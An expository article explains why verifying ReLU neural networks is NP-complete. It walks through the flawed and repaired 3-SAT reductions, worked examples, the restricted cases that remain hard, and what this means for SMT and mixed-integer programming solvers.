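# Why verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, and how this shapes the choice between SMT solvers and mixed-integer programming

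## The verification question and the concepts it needs

Verifying a neural network means trying either to prove that it obeys a stated property on every input in some region or to find an input that breaks the property. Testing cannot prove this, because even a tiny region of real-valued inputs contains infinitely many points. Most of the theory is about networks that use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, the function max(0, z), which leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative values into 0. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) argued that verifying even simple properties of these networks is NP-complete, and no known algorithm solves every instance of an NP-complete problem in reasonable time. People still verify ReLU networks, using older general-purpose SMT and mixed-integer programming solvers as well as newer tools built for the task.

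### Networks and queries

A feedforward network computes its output one layer at a time. Each layer takes a list of numbers h from the previous layer (the first takes the input x), computes z = Wh + b, and applies an activation function to each entry of z. The matrix W contains the weights, and the list b contains constant offsets called biases. Training sets W and b, which stay fixed during verification. In a ReLU network, the hidden layers (those between input and output) apply ReLU, while the last layer usually outputs z unchanged. Each entry of a hidden layer is a neuron. Its entry in z is its value before activation, and applying ReLU to that value gives its output.

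Some networks of this kind are easy to understand. In the lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks*, Bollig (2026) gives one with three hidden neurons that computes the larger of two numbers as ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2) − ReLU(−x2). He then keeps the layout but changes the weights to values such as 0.33 and 1.13, and remarks that it is now less clear what the network computes. Trained networks have thousands or millions of weights like those.

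A verification query consists of a network f, a set X of allowed inputs and a set Y of bad outputs. The question is whether some x in X gives an output f(x) in Y. Such an x is a counterexample. Linear equations and inequalities usually describe both sets (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026, *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*). A query is satisfiable if a counterexample exists, which means that the property fails, and unsatisfiable if none exists, which means that the property holds. The annual competition for verification tools follows the same convention. Its specifications define counterexamples, so a tool proves a property by showing that nothing meets the specification (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

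An image classifier has one input per pixel value and one output per label, and its answer is the label with the largest output. Suppose it correctly labels a photograph x0 as a dog. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) calls the network δ-locally robust at x0 if every input within distance δ of x0 gets the same label. If distance means the largest change to any one pixel value, the allowed inputs form a box in which each value may move up or down by up to δ. The bad outputs are those where some other label scores at least as high as "dog". With ten labels, this gives nine linear conditions. Meeting any one of them violates robustness, so a verifier can check them as nine separate queries. The 2026 competition included fully connected ReLU image classifiers with 784 or 3,072 inputs.

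For a controller, the natural requirement is that its command stays within limits. In one of the competition's benchmarks, a network keeps a taxiing aircraft near the centre line of a taxiway. Its four inputs are the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two variables between −0.8 and 0.8 that represent changes in the surroundings. The output must stay inside a band around a linear formula of the inputs, and any output above or below the band is bad. The file format of the time could not express a band that moves with the input, so the benchmark adds connections that carry the inputs through to the output layer. An older and more famous case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, whose prototype consists of 45 networks with 300 ReLUs each. *Reluplex* proved, among other things, that the networks always report "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft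 is far enough away.

### A worked example

A network with two hidden neurons already shows much of the difficulty. Its inputs x1 and x2 each range over [−1, 1], and it computes:

- z1 = x1 + x2
- z2 = x1 − x2
- y = ReLU(z1) + ReLU(z2)

The property to prove is that y stays below 2.5. The query therefore asks whether any point of the square gives y ≥ 2.5.

We can check this property by hand. The ReLU of a linear expression is convex (its graph bends only upwards), and a sum of convex functions is convex, so y is convex and reaches its maximum over the square at a corner. At (1, 1), z1 = 2 and z2 = 0, so y = 2. At (1, −1), z1 = 0 and z2 = 2, so y is again 2. At the other two corners, y = 0. The true maximum is therefore 2, and the property holds by a margin of 0.5.

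This shortcut depends on both neurons having positive output weights. *Learning to Split* (2025) uses a toy network of nearly the same shape, −ReLU(2·x1) + ReLU(x1 − x2), but with a negative weight on one neuron. On the same square, the output is −2, 0, 0 and 0 at the corners but 1 at (0, −1), halfway along an edge, so checking only the corners would miss the larger value. A box with n inputs also has 2^n corners, which rules the method out for images even where the output is convex.

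Bounding each neuron separately and adding the bounds takes less computation. Neither z1 nor z2 can exceed 2, so y cannot exceed 4. This bound is valid, but it is above 2.5, so it doesn't prove the property. It is loose because z1 reaches 2 only at (1, 1) and z2 reaches 2 only at (1, −1), so no single input makes both equal 2.

Adding the bounds in this way is sound but incomplete. A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false property, and complete if, given enough time, it decides every query. The bound of 4 is enough to certify that y stays below 4.5, but not to decide whether y stays below 2.5. Testing a thousand random inputs and declaring the network safe when none of them fails would be unsound, because an untested input might fail. A complete verifier can still run past any practical time limit. The competition treats a wrong answer as much worse than a timeout. Ladner and colleagues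 report that a wrong answer loses 150 points, a right one earns 10, and a timeout scores 0.

### Phases and stability

A ReLU has two phases. It is active when z ≥ 0 and outputs z, and inactive when z ≤ 0 and outputs 0. Some authors assign z = 0 to one phase, while *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) counts it as both, which does no harm because both phases give the same output there.

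A phase pattern is a choice of phase for every ReLU in the network. Once the pattern is fixed, every neuron's value and the output are linear functions of the input, plus constants. In the worked example, when both neurons are active, the output is (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) = 2·x1, which holds wherever both sums are at least 0. Checking whether 2·x1 can reach 2.5 there involves only linear constraints, and it cannot, since x1 is at most 1. Two neurons allow four patterns, and n neurons allow up to 2^n.

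A neuron is stable if its phase is provably the same for all allowed inputs, which is often the case, and unstable otherwise. As *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) sets out, verifiers judge stability from lower and upper limits on z. A neuron is always active if its lower limit is above 0, always inactive if its upper limit is 0 or less, and unstable otherwise. In the worked example, z1 and z2 both range over [−2, 2], so both neurons are unstable. If the region shrinks to x1 in [0.5, 1] and x2 in [−0.2, 0.2], z1 and z2 stay between 0.3 and 1.2, so both neurons are stable and the output is 2·x1 throughout.

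Stability therefore depends on the network, the input region, and how tight the calculated limits are. A neuron whose true range is [0.1, 3] still counts as unstable if a rough calculation gives [−1, 4]. Tightening the limits can be well worth the effort, because U unstable neurons allow up to 2^U patterns, as *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) notes, and each neuron that becomes stable halves that number. The effect of the region showed early on. In their paper on adversarial robustness, Katz and colleagues could check robustness around a single input for networks with several hundred neurons, but across a whole input domain only for networks with a few dozen. This was partly because the second case required encoding the network twice, and partly because the larger domain left fewer ReLUs fixed.

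### What "NP-complete" means here

Complexity theory classifies yes-or-no questions by how the work of answering them grows with the length of the question. The length of a verification query is the number of digits needed to write down its weights, biases and constraints, so the theory assumes that these are rational numbers. A problem is in the class P if some algorithm answers every instance in a number of steps bounded by a polynomial in the length n, such as n² or n³. It is in NP if every instance whose answer is yes has a short certificate, which is evidence that can be checked in polynomial time. Finding the certificate may take far longer than checking it. A problem is in coNP if every instance whose answer is no has a short certificate.

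The standard example of an NP problem is 3-SAT. An instance is a logical formula made of clauses, each of which joins three literals with "or"; a literal is a true/false variable or its negation. The question is whether some assignment of truth values makes every clause true. Bollig gives this one:

(X1 or X2 or X3) and (not X1 or X2 or not X3) and (not X2 or X3 or X4)

Setting X2 and X3 to true satisfies the formula, whatever the values of the other two variables, and this is quick to check. Finding a satisfying assignment by trial and error can take up to 16 attempts with four variables and about 10^30 with a hundred.

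A problem is NP-hard if one can translate every problem in NP into it in polynomial time. A polynomial-time algorithm for it would therefore give one for every problem in NP. A problem is NP-complete if it is NP-hard and also belongs to NP. Because 3-SAT is NP-complete, any problem that 3-SAT can be translated into in polynomial time is NP-hard, and the proof for ReLU networks uses such a translation. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem or proved that none exists, though most researchers believe that none does. These results concern the worst instances, so solvers may still do well on many of the instances people care about.

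Solving a linear program (LP) means finding real numbers that satisfy a list of linear equations and inequalities, sometimes while maximizing or minimizing a linear expression. Algorithms can do this in polynomial time. Bollig observes that a query on a network without ReLUs, with linear constraints on inputs and outputs, reduces to an LP. A query on a ReLU network also reduces to an LP once its phase pattern is fixed. Verification is hard because we don't know in advance which pattern to check.

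Deciding whether a counterexample exists is in NP because a proposed counterexample can be checked by running it through the network. (The proof must also show that if any counterexample exists, there is one with reasonably few digits.) Deciding whether the property holds on every allowed input is the same question with yes and no exchanged, and it is coNP-complete. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024) make this distinction in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, where they call verification coNP-hard and credit Katz and colleagues with NP-hardness for its complement. Much of the literature is less careful, and a paper that states that "verification is NP-complete" is referring to the search for a counterexample.

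The difference between asking whether a counterexample exists and asking whether none exists hardly matters for running time, since an algorithm that always answers one question can answer the other by flipping its reply. It matters a good deal for the evidence a solver can provide. A counterexample is a short list of numbers that anyone can check, but in general there is no comparably short evidence that none exists, unless NP and coNP are equal, which most researchers doubt.

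### Two kinds of general solver

The two kinds of solver traditionally applied to these queries existed long before anyone used them on neural networks. A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver decides whether a formula that mixes logical choices with arithmetic can be true, and engineers had used such solvers to check programs and circuits. Usually, one component searches over the true/false choices and another checks whether the arithmetic constraints they imply are consistent. A mixed-integer program (MIP) is a linear program in which some variables must take whole-number values. MIP solvers come from operations research, where they are used to plan schedules and delivery routes. For a ReLU network, a true/false choice in SMT or a 0/1 variable in MIP records each neuron's phase, and linear constraints describe everything else. At first, neither kind of solver could handle large networks.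 When *Reluplex* appeared, Katz and colleagues reported that existing dedicated tools could handle only very small networks, such as those with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons.

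## The proof that the problem is NP-complete

One part of the proof shows that the problem is in NP, and the other translates 3-SAT into it. Katz and colleagues gave both parts in an appendix to *Reluplex*, but each had a flaw. In *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2021) found the flaws and repaired them without changing the result.

### Membership in NP

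Katz and colleagues proposed using the counterexample itself as the certificate. Running it through the network and checking the query's conditions takes time polynomial in the size of the query and in the number of digits of the input.

The gap in the 2017 proof is that it does not limit how many digits a counterexample might need. A certificate must be short, meaning that its length is at most a polynomial in the length of the query. Inputs are real numbers, so the proof does not rule out a query whose only counterexample is √2, which has infinitely many decimal digits.

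The worry would be justified if the activation function squared its input. Squaring 1/2 thirty times gives 2^(−2^30), which has more than a billion binary digits, and a query could require one of the inputs to equal that number. A correct proof therefore has to use the fact that ReLU networks can't square their inputs.

Sälzer and Lange use it by choosing a different certificate, the phase pattern, which needs only one bit per ReLU. Checking a pattern takes four steps:

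1. Introduce a variable for every input, every neuron's value before activation and every neuron's output, and write down the linear equations that connect one layer to the next.
2. For each neuron, let z be its value before activation and h its output. If the pattern makes the neuron active, add z ≥ 0 and h = z. If the pattern makes it inactive, add z ≤ 0 and h = 0.
3. Add the query's own linear conditions on the inputs and outputs.
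4. Solve the resulting LP.

Each neuron adds only a few constraints, so the length of the LP is proportional to the length of the query, and algorithms can solve it in polynomial time. If the LP has a solution, its input values are a counterexample, because the constraints in step 2 force every neuron to compute its ReLU correctly. Conversely, every counterexample gives a pattern that passes the check, since running the network on that input shows which neurons are active.

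In the worked example from the previous section, we want to know whether y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2) can reach 2.5 when both inputs lie in [−1, 1]. There are four patterns, under which y equals 2·x1, x1 + x2, x1 − x2 or 0. None of these expressions can reach 2.5 on the square, so none of the four LPs has a solution. If we lower the threshold to 2, the pattern "both active" becomes a certificate. Its LP requires 2·x1 ≥ 2 and both sums to be at least 0, and x1 = 1, x2 = 0 is a solution. This one pattern proves that a counterexample exists at 2, but we had to check all four to rule one out at 2.5.

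The LP also supplies the limit on digits that the 2017 argument lacked. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, a longer version of their paper, derive it from the standard theorem that if an LP with rational coefficients has an optimal solution, it has one whose length is polynomial in the length of the LP. This holds because one can always find an optimal solution by turning some of the constraints into equations and solving those. Cramer's rule then expresses each coordinate as a ratio of two determinants made from the LP's coefficients. A determinant with N rows, whose entries are whole numbers of at most b digits, has at most about N·(b + log N) digits. Fractional coefficients increase this number somewhat, but it remains polynomial.

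So if a query has any counterexample, it has one that is short enough to write down, and √2 can never be the only one. The certificate that Katz and colleagues proposed therefore works, although proving this requires the phase pattern. The proof also shows that only the ReLUs require guessing. A query with k ReLUs requires k bits, however many real-valued inputs the network has. Trying every pattern means solving 2^k LPs, which takes polynomial time if k stays below some fixed limit.

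The argument with phase patterns also works for unbounded regions, where a quicker proof through mixed-integer programming (MIP) may not. Deciding whether a MIP has a solution is itself NP-complete, so one could try translating the verification query into a MIP. Sälzer and Lange point out that the usual translation needs finite lower and upper bounds for every neuron, which may not exist unless the query confines each input to a finite range.

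The argument also extends to any activation function made of finitely many straight pieces. The certificate then names the piece on which each neuron lies. The two pieces of ReLU meet at 0, but neighbouring pieces of such a function may have a jump between them. The boundary point then belongs to only one piece, and the other needs a strict inequality. LPs don't allow strict inequalities, so one replaces a strict condition a < b with a + δ ≤ b, where δ is an extra variable, and maximizes δ. The strict condition can be met if and only if δ can be positive.

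*Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) applies this device to queries whose own conditions are strict. The problem is to decide whether two classifiers, such as a network and a smaller version of it, always choose the same label. They disagree on an input when the label chosen by one scores strictly below another label in the other network, so the query needs strict inequalities. Deciding whether such an input exists is also NP-complete. Teuber and colleagues also repaired an earlier proof about a related comparison, in which some of the same researchers had guessed an input without limiting its length, by guessing phases instead.

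### Logical operations as neurons

To prove that the problem is NP-hard, we need a procedure that rewrites any 3-SAT formula as a verification query in polynomial time. The procedure doesn't have to solve the formula, but the query must have a counterexample exactly when the formula has a satisfying assignment.

Katz and colleagues build the network from small parts that they call gadgets, one for each logical operation. Every variable of the formula becomes an input of the network, with 1 for true and 0 for false. If we assume for now that inputs take only these two values, three gadgets are enough:

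- not(x) = 1 − x
- or(x1, x2, x3) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2 − x3)
- and(y1, …, ym) = y1 + … + ym, which equals m only if every y is 1

The "not" and "and" gadgets are linear, so only the "or" gadget is nonlinear. If all three inputs are 0, the expression inside the ReLU is 1 and the gadget outputs 0. If one input is 1, the expression is 0 and the gadget outputs 1. If two or three inputs are 1, the expression is negative, the ReLU turns it into 0, and the gadget still outputs 1.

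To see why this cap matters, take the 3-SAT formula from the previous section, with its variables now numbered from 0:

(X0 or X1 or X2) and (not X0 or X1 or not X2) and (not X1 or X2 or X3)

A linear count of true literals can't show whether every clause is satisfied, because extra true literals in one clause can offset a clause that has none. The assignment (1, 1, 1, 0) satisfies the formula and makes 3, 1 and 1 literals true in the three clauses, for a total of 5. The assignment (1, 0, 1, 1) makes 2, 0 and 3 literals true, which is also 5, but the second clause fails. With the "or" gadgets, each satisfied clause counts as 1, so the totals are 3 and 2, and requiring a total of 3 accepts only the first assignment.

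The complete network computes the "or" gadget of each clause, with "not" gadgets in front of the negated variables, and adds up the results. Some values must pass through a layer unchanged so that they arrive together with the others. Katz and colleagues allow neurons that do this, but a strict ReLU network doesn't have them. Sälzer and Lange replace each of these neurons with two ReLUs, using the identity v = ReLU(v) − ReLU(−v), which at most doubles the number of neurons.

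### Forcing inputs to be 0 or 1

The assumption that inputs are 0 or 1 still has to be enforced, and the query's linear conditions on the inputs can't do this, because if they allow both 0 and 1 for an input, they also allow every value in between. As it stands, the construction therefore fails. If every input is 1/2, every literal, negated or not, also has the value 1/2, so the literals of each clause add up to 3/2 and each "or" gadget outputs 1. The total is then the required m, whatever the formula is. An example is the formula made of the eight clauses that combine X0, X1 and X2 with every possible choice of negations. Each assignment makes one of these clauses false, so none satisfies all eight, yet the input (1/2, 1/2, 1/2) produces the required total of 8.

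Katz and colleagues saw the need for another gadget to keep the inputs near 0 or 1. They chose a very small number ε and added to the network, for each input x,

ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε),

with the requirement that the result lie between 0 and ε. They claimed that, for x in [0, 1], this holds only if x is within ε of 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange show that it holds for every x in [0, 1]. With ε = 0.1, the gadget outputs 0.1 at x = 0, falls to 0 at x = 0.1, stays at 0 until x = 0.9 and climbs back to 0.1 at x = 1. All of these values lie between 0 and 0.1, so the requirement excludes nothing. In particular, x = 1/2 gives 0 and is allowed. The published reduction therefore produces a query with a counterexample for every formula, including the unsatisfiable ones, and so proves nothing about hardness.

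A small change to the output requirement fixes the gadget. The output is highest when the input is 0 or 1, so requiring an output between ε/2 and ε allows only inputs within ε/2 of those values. Katz and colleagues repaired the gadget in an extended version of their paper, as Sälzer and Lange acknowledge, but that version still lacks a limit on the length of the guessed input.

The repair by Sälzer and Lange does away with ε altogether. Their gadget is

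bool(x) = ReLU(1/2 − x) + ReLU(x − 1/2) − 1/2.

At most one of the two ReLUs is positive at any x, and their sum is the distance between x and 1/2. The gadget subtracts 1/2 from this distance, so it outputs 0 exactly when x is 0 or 1. Its output is −1/2 at x = 1/2, −1/4 at x = 1/4 and 1 at x = 2. If the query requires every bool gadget to output 0, every input must be 0 or 1, so the query needs no separate conditions on the inputs. The other gadgets then work as intended, and the total equals m exactly when the inputs form a satisfying assignment.

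The 2018 hardness proof by Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska has a similar problem with representing truth values by real numbers. It uses the sign of a number to represent true or false. Sälzer and Lange object that adding the same number to two numbers with the same sign can give results with different signs. For example, −3 and −1 are both negative, but adding 2 to each gives −1 and 1. Two inputs that are supposed to represent the same truth value can therefore lead to different results later in the computation.

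### The complete reduction in one hidden layer

Sälzer and Lange also give a more compact reduction that produces a network with one hidden layer and one output. For the formula above, with n = 4 variables and m = 3 clauses, the network is small enough to work through by hand.

For each variable, the hidden layer contains the two ReLUs of the bool gadget. Write r for their sum, so that

r = ReLU(1/2 − x) + ReLU(x − 1/2).

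When x lies in [0, 1], r is at most 1/2, and it reaches 1/2 only at 0 and 1.

Each clause needs one more ReLU. A clause fails only when all three of its literals are false, so let s be the sum of their values. If the clause fails, s = 0 and 1 − s = 1. If the clause holds, s is at least 1 and 1 − s is 0 or less. Hence ReLU(1 − s) equals 1 for a clause that fails and 0 for a clause that holds. Since a negated variable has the value 1 − x, the three clauses give

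- p1 = ReLU(1 − x0 − x1 − x2)
- p2 = ReLU(1 − (1 − x0) − x1 − (1 − x2)) = ReLU(x0 − x1 + x2 − 1)
- p3 = ReLU(1 − (1 − x1) − x2 − x3) = ReLU(x1 − x2 − x3)

The output adds the terms for the variables and subtracts the terms for the clauses:

y = r0 + r1 + r2 + r3 − p1 − p2 − p3

This makes 2n + m = 11 ReLUs. The query allows each input to lie anywhere in [0, 1] and asks whether y can equal n/2 = 2. A few inputs show how it behaves:

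| Input (x0, x1, x2, x3) | Sum of the r terms | p1 | p2 | p3 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 0) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| (0, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 0, 1, 1) | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1/2, 1, 1, 0) | 3/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3/2 |
| (1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The assignment (1, 1, 1, 0) satisfies the formula, and y reaches 2. The assignment (0, 0, 0, 0) fails the first clause and (1, 0, 1, 1) fails the second, which subtracts 1 from y in each case. In the fourth row, x0 is 1/2. Every clause holds whatever the value of X0, so the clause terms are all 0, but r0 is 0 rather than 1/2 and y is only 3/2. Setting every input to 1/2, which broke the earlier construction, now gives 0.

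The general proof works the same way. The r terms add up to at most n/2, because each is at most 1/2. The clause terms are never negative, so subtracting them cannot raise the output. The output can reach n/2 only if every r is 1/2 and every clause term is 0. The first condition forces every input to be 0 or 1, and the second means that every clause holds, so any counterexample is a satisfying assignment. Conversely, a satisfying assignment, written as zeros and ones, gives y = n/2.

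The output cannot exceed n/2 on this region, so y ≥ n/2 is equivalent to y = n/2. The query can therefore take the same form as in the worked example, where a bad output was y ≥ 2.5. For the formula here, a bad output is y ≥ 2, and the property to prove is y < 2. This property holds exactly when the formula has no satisfying assignment, so a verifier that decided all such properties quickly would also decide 3-SAT quickly.

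Building the network takes little time. It has one input for each variable, and every weight is −1, 0 or 1. A formula with 50 variables and 200 clauses becomes a network with 300 ReLUs, as many as one of the ACAS Xu networks, so hard instances need not be enormous. This doesn't mean the ACAS Xu networks themselves are hard to verify, because their weights come from training and need not resemble an encoded formula.

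For each variable, one ReLU of the pair is active when x is below 1/2 and the other when x is above 1/2, so choosing which ReLU is active amounts to choosing false or true. The 11 ReLUs have 2^11 = 2,048 conceivable phase patterns. But both ReLUs of a pair can have the same phase only at x = 1/2, where the output cannot reach its target, so the search only has to cover the 16 truth assignments of the four variables.

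#### How much precision the reduction needs

Testing whether an output is exactly 2 may seem fragile, since software usually works with rounded numbers. If x0 were 0.9999 in the first row of the table, y would be 1.9999. A reader might suspect that the problem is hard only because such near misses are difficult to tell from true solutions.

That suspicion is wrong, at least for formulas whose clauses each contain three different variables. Suppose that no assignment satisfies the formula. Take any allowed input and round each x to 0 or 1, whichever is nearer. Let e be the distance by which a variable moves, so that its r term was 1/2 − e before rounding. The rounded assignment must fail some clause. All three literals of that clause are 0 after rounding, so before rounding their values were the three distances ea, eb and ec of the variables involved. The clause term was therefore at least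 1 − ea − eb − ec. Putting the pieces together, y before rounding was at most

n/2 − (sum of all e) − (1 − ea − eb − ec).

The sum of all e includes ea, eb and ec, so this is at most n/2 − 1.

The largest possible output is thus n/2 if the formula is satisfiable and at most n/2 − 1 if it isn't. An algorithm that found the maximum to within any fixed numerical tolerance below 1/2 would decide 3-SAT, so even this rough approximation is NP-hard.

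The same gap makes the proof work for strict inequalities. Every input must now lie strictly between 0 and 1, and the output must be strictly greater than n/2 − 1/2. If the formula is satisfiable, inputs in this range that are close enough to a satisfying assignment meet these conditions, because the output changes continuously. If the formula is unsatisfiable, no input meets them. Teuber and colleagues proved hardness for strict inequalities with their own gadget, ε − x + ReLU(2x − 1). Requiring its output to lie strictly between 0 and ε keeps each input within ε of 0 or 1, but not equal to either. With m clauses, choosing ε below 1/(m + 3) keeps the small errors from adding up enough to make an unsatisfiable formula appear satisfiable.

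### Where the "or" is hidden

A conjunction of linear constraints, meaning a list that must all hold at once, is easy to solve because it is an LP. The difficulty begins when constraints are joined by "or". A 3-SAT formula contains many "or"s, but a verification query seems to contain none, because the network is a list of equations, and the input region and the set of bad outputs are each described by a list of linear conditions.

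The "or" is inside the ReLU. The constraint h = ReLU(z) looks like one equation, but it means

(z ≤ 0 and h = 0) or (z ≥ 0 and h = z).

No conjunction of linear constraints on z and h can replace the ReLU constraint h = ReLU(z). If two points satisfy such a conjunction, so does their midpoint. The pairs (z, h) = (−1, 0) and (1, 1) both satisfy the ReLU constraint, but their midpoint (0, 1/2) doesn't, because ReLU(0) is 0. The bool gadget relies on this difference. Its equation, ReLU(1/2 − x) + ReLU(x − 1/2) = 1/2, holds exactly when x is 0 or 1, a condition that linear constraints on x alone can't express.

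Bollig translates ReLU networks into linear real arithmetic, a logic that combines linear inequalities using "and", "or", "not" and quantifiers such as "there is". His formula for a network contains one "or" per ReLU and is about as long as the network's description, so the translation takes polynomial time. The formula grows exponentially only if one expands it into a list of pure conjunctions, one for each phase pattern. The logic can also express questions that the NP argument does not cover, such as whether every possible output has an input that produces it. That question needs both "for every" and "there is", whereas a search for a counterexample needs only "there is".

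Katz and colleagues don't write out the "or" in each ReLU. Instead, they extend linear arithmetic with a new basic constraint, ReLU(x, y), which is true when y = max(0, x). Any query then becomes a conjunction of linear and ReLU constraints, which is the form the Reluplex algorithm works on. The shorter notation doesn't reduce the complexity. Deciding whether a conjunction of linear constraints is satisfiable is in P, but allowing ReLU constraints makes the problem NP-complete. To show membership in NP, one guesses a phase for each ReLU constraint and solves an LP. For hardness, the network with 11 ReLUs, written as constraints, is one of these conjunctions.

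In an SMT solver, the arithmetic component normally receives only conjunctions of linear constraints, which are easy to solve. If ReLU constraints count as arithmetic, this component must solve an NP-complete problem, even when the formula contains no explicit "or". It must then either split each ReLU into its two phases or leave the case split to the search component.

A MIP has the same difficulty in its 0/1 variables. The bool gadget uses two ReLUs to constrain a variable to be 0 or 1, and a 0/1 variable can record the phase of a ReLU whose values have known bounds. Each formulation can therefore represent the other's choices, so switching between them doesn't make the worst case easier.

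## Which restrictions leave the problem hard

Sälzer and Lange designed the network in their hardness proof to encode a formula, and training would hardly ever produce anything like it. Researchers have therefore tested whether verification stays hard when the network or the query is restricted. It usually does, but a few restrictions allow polynomial-time algorithms.

As noted earlier, verification is easy for linear networks, which have no ReLUs, and for networks whose number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2024) adds that checking robustness and deciding whether two networks compute the same function are also easy for linear networks, because any violation must be a solution to one of a short list of LPs.

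### Small neurons and simple weights

The 3-SAT reduction works with one hidden layer and one output, so neither depth nor multiple outputs are necessary for hardness. Sälzer and Lange state that the problem stays NP-hard even if every ReLU has only one input with a nonzero weight, as long as the network may also contain linear neurons that add several values.

The reduction encodes the clauses with linear neurons and query constraints instead of ReLUs. For the clause (not X0 or X1 or not X2), a linear neuron computes (1 − x0) + x1 + (1 − x2), and the query requires the result to be at least 1. For inputs of 0 or 1, this holds exactly when the clause is true. The only ReLUs left are in the bool gadgets, which keep the inputs at 0 or 1, and each of these ReLUs reads a single input.

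The printed proof has a small gap. It requires the outputs of the bool gadgets to add up to 0 but doesn't limit the inputs, so positive and negative outputs can cancel. For example, the formula with all eight clauses on X0, X1 and X2, plus the clause (X0 or X1 or X3), is unsatisfiable. But at the input (1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 5/2), three gadgets output −1/2 and the fourth outputs 3/2, so the sum is 0. Every clause also adds up to at least 1, so the query still has a counterexample. Restricting the inputs to [0, 1] repairs the proof, because the gadget's output is never positive there.

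For networks without linear neurons, they prove hardness with at most two inputs per neuron. The "or" gadget of the original reduction reads three values at once, so they replace it with a chain:

ReLU(1 − ReLU(ReLU(1 − x1 − x2) − x3))

The innermost ReLU outputs 1 only if x1 and x2 are both 0. The next one outputs 1 only if x3 is 0 as well, and the outermost turns this 1 into 0.

The weights can be almost anything. For any positive rational numbers c and d, the problem is NP-hard for networks whose weights and biases all come from the three values −c, 0 and d. The gadgets can no longer use convenient constants such as 1/2, so the numbers that represent true and false have to change. The expression

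d − c·ReLU(−c·x) − c·ReLU(d·x)

equals 0 at exactly two points, x = 1/c and x = −d/c². Requiring it to be 0 leaves x two possible values, one for true and one for false. With c = 0.33 and d = 1.13, these are about 3.03 and −10.38. Further gadgets rescale the values, which brings the network to eight layers. If the query may contain conditions that link several inputs, the two values −c and c are enough. Hardness therefore doesn't depend on weights that fit together neatly.

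### Narrow networks

The one-layer reduction needs a network whose width grows with the formula, but limiting the width doesn't make verification easy either if the depth can grow. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) prove in *Iterated Narrow Networks* that verification is NP-complete for feedforward ReLU networks with at most four neurons per layer, where the allowed inputs and the bad outputs are convex regions of the four-dimensional unit cube. If both width and depth had fixed limits, the number of ReLUs would also be limited, and the problem would be easy.

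The proof uses Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on a tape one step at a time, and every problem in NP has one that checks certificates in polynomial time. A block of narrow layers carries out one step of this machine, and the network has one copy of the block for each step. The certificate is part of the network's input, so a counterexample exists exactly when some certificate passes the check.

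With only four neurons per layer, a whole tape of bits has to fit into one or two numbers. Bournez and colleagues write the tape in base 4, using the digit 1 for the bit 0 and the digit 3 for the bit 1. The bits 101 become 0.313 in base 4, which is 55/64. An infinite tape that starts with 0 gives a number between 1/3 and 1/2, and one that starts with 1 gives a number between 5/6 and 1. A continuous function can read the first bit by rising from 0 to 1 in the gap. Ordinary binary has no such gap, because 0.0111… and 0.1 are the same number. The first digit changes abruptly there, so a ReLU network, which computes a continuous function, can't read it.

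Most points of the cube don't encode any tape, but a convex input region still includes them. Such a point could produce a false counterexample, much as the input 1/2 did before the bool gadget excluded it. The network detects invalid inputs instead of converting them into valid ones, because any continuous map from a convex region into the set of valid codes sends every point to the same code. The fourth coordinate starts at 0, then becomes positive and stays positive if the network reads an invalid digit. An output counts as bad only if this coordinate is still 0.

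The same construction applies to a network that runs in a loop, as a controller does. With no limit on the number of rounds, the problem of whether the loop ever reaches a bad region is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can answer every instance.

### Few inputs

Verification is easier when a network has few inputs. Image classifiers have hundreds, but the taxiing controller in the competition has four. In a network with one hidden layer, each neuron switches phase along a line if there are two inputs, a plane if there are three, and a hyperplane in general. A hundred lines divide the plane into at most 5,051 regions, so with two inputs and a hundred neurons, at most 5,051 of the about 10^30 combinations of phases can occur.

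Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, turn this into an algorithm for deeper networks. Let d be the number of inputs, n the largest number of neurons in a hidden layer and ℓ the number of layers, counting the output layer but not the inputs. The algorithm works as follows:

1. List the regions into which the first hidden layer divides the input space. There are at most about n^d of them, and the layer is linear on each.
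2. On each region, the values before activation in the next layer are also linear in the input, so that layer divides the region into at most about n^d smaller ones. Repeat this for every hidden layer.
3. Solve an LP on each final region for each output condition to be checked.

The total is about n^((ℓ−1)d) regions, multiplied by a polynomial in the length of the query. This is polynomial when d and ℓ are fixed, which gives a third easy case. But the exponent grows quickly. For four inputs and three hidden layers of 100 neurons, the formula gives 100^12, or 10^24.

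#### Could a better algorithm avoid the exponent?

Ideally, an algorithm would run in time f(d)·N^c, where N is the length of the query, f is any function and c is a constant that doesn't depend on d. A problem with such an algorithm is called fixed-parameter tractable. For N = 1,000 and d = 10, a running time of 2^d·N² is about a billion steps, while N^d is 10^30.

To argue that a problem has no algorithm of this kind, complexity theorists use a sequence of classes W[1], W[2] and so on, each containing the one before. W[t] is based on the problem of deciding whether a logical circuit can be satisfied by setting exactly k of its inputs to true. The circuits have bounded depth, and no path through them passes through more than t gates with three or more inputs. A problem is W[t]-hard if every problem in W[t] translates into it without making the parameter depend on the length of the instance.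 Most researchers believe that W[1]-hard problems are not fixed-parameter tractable.

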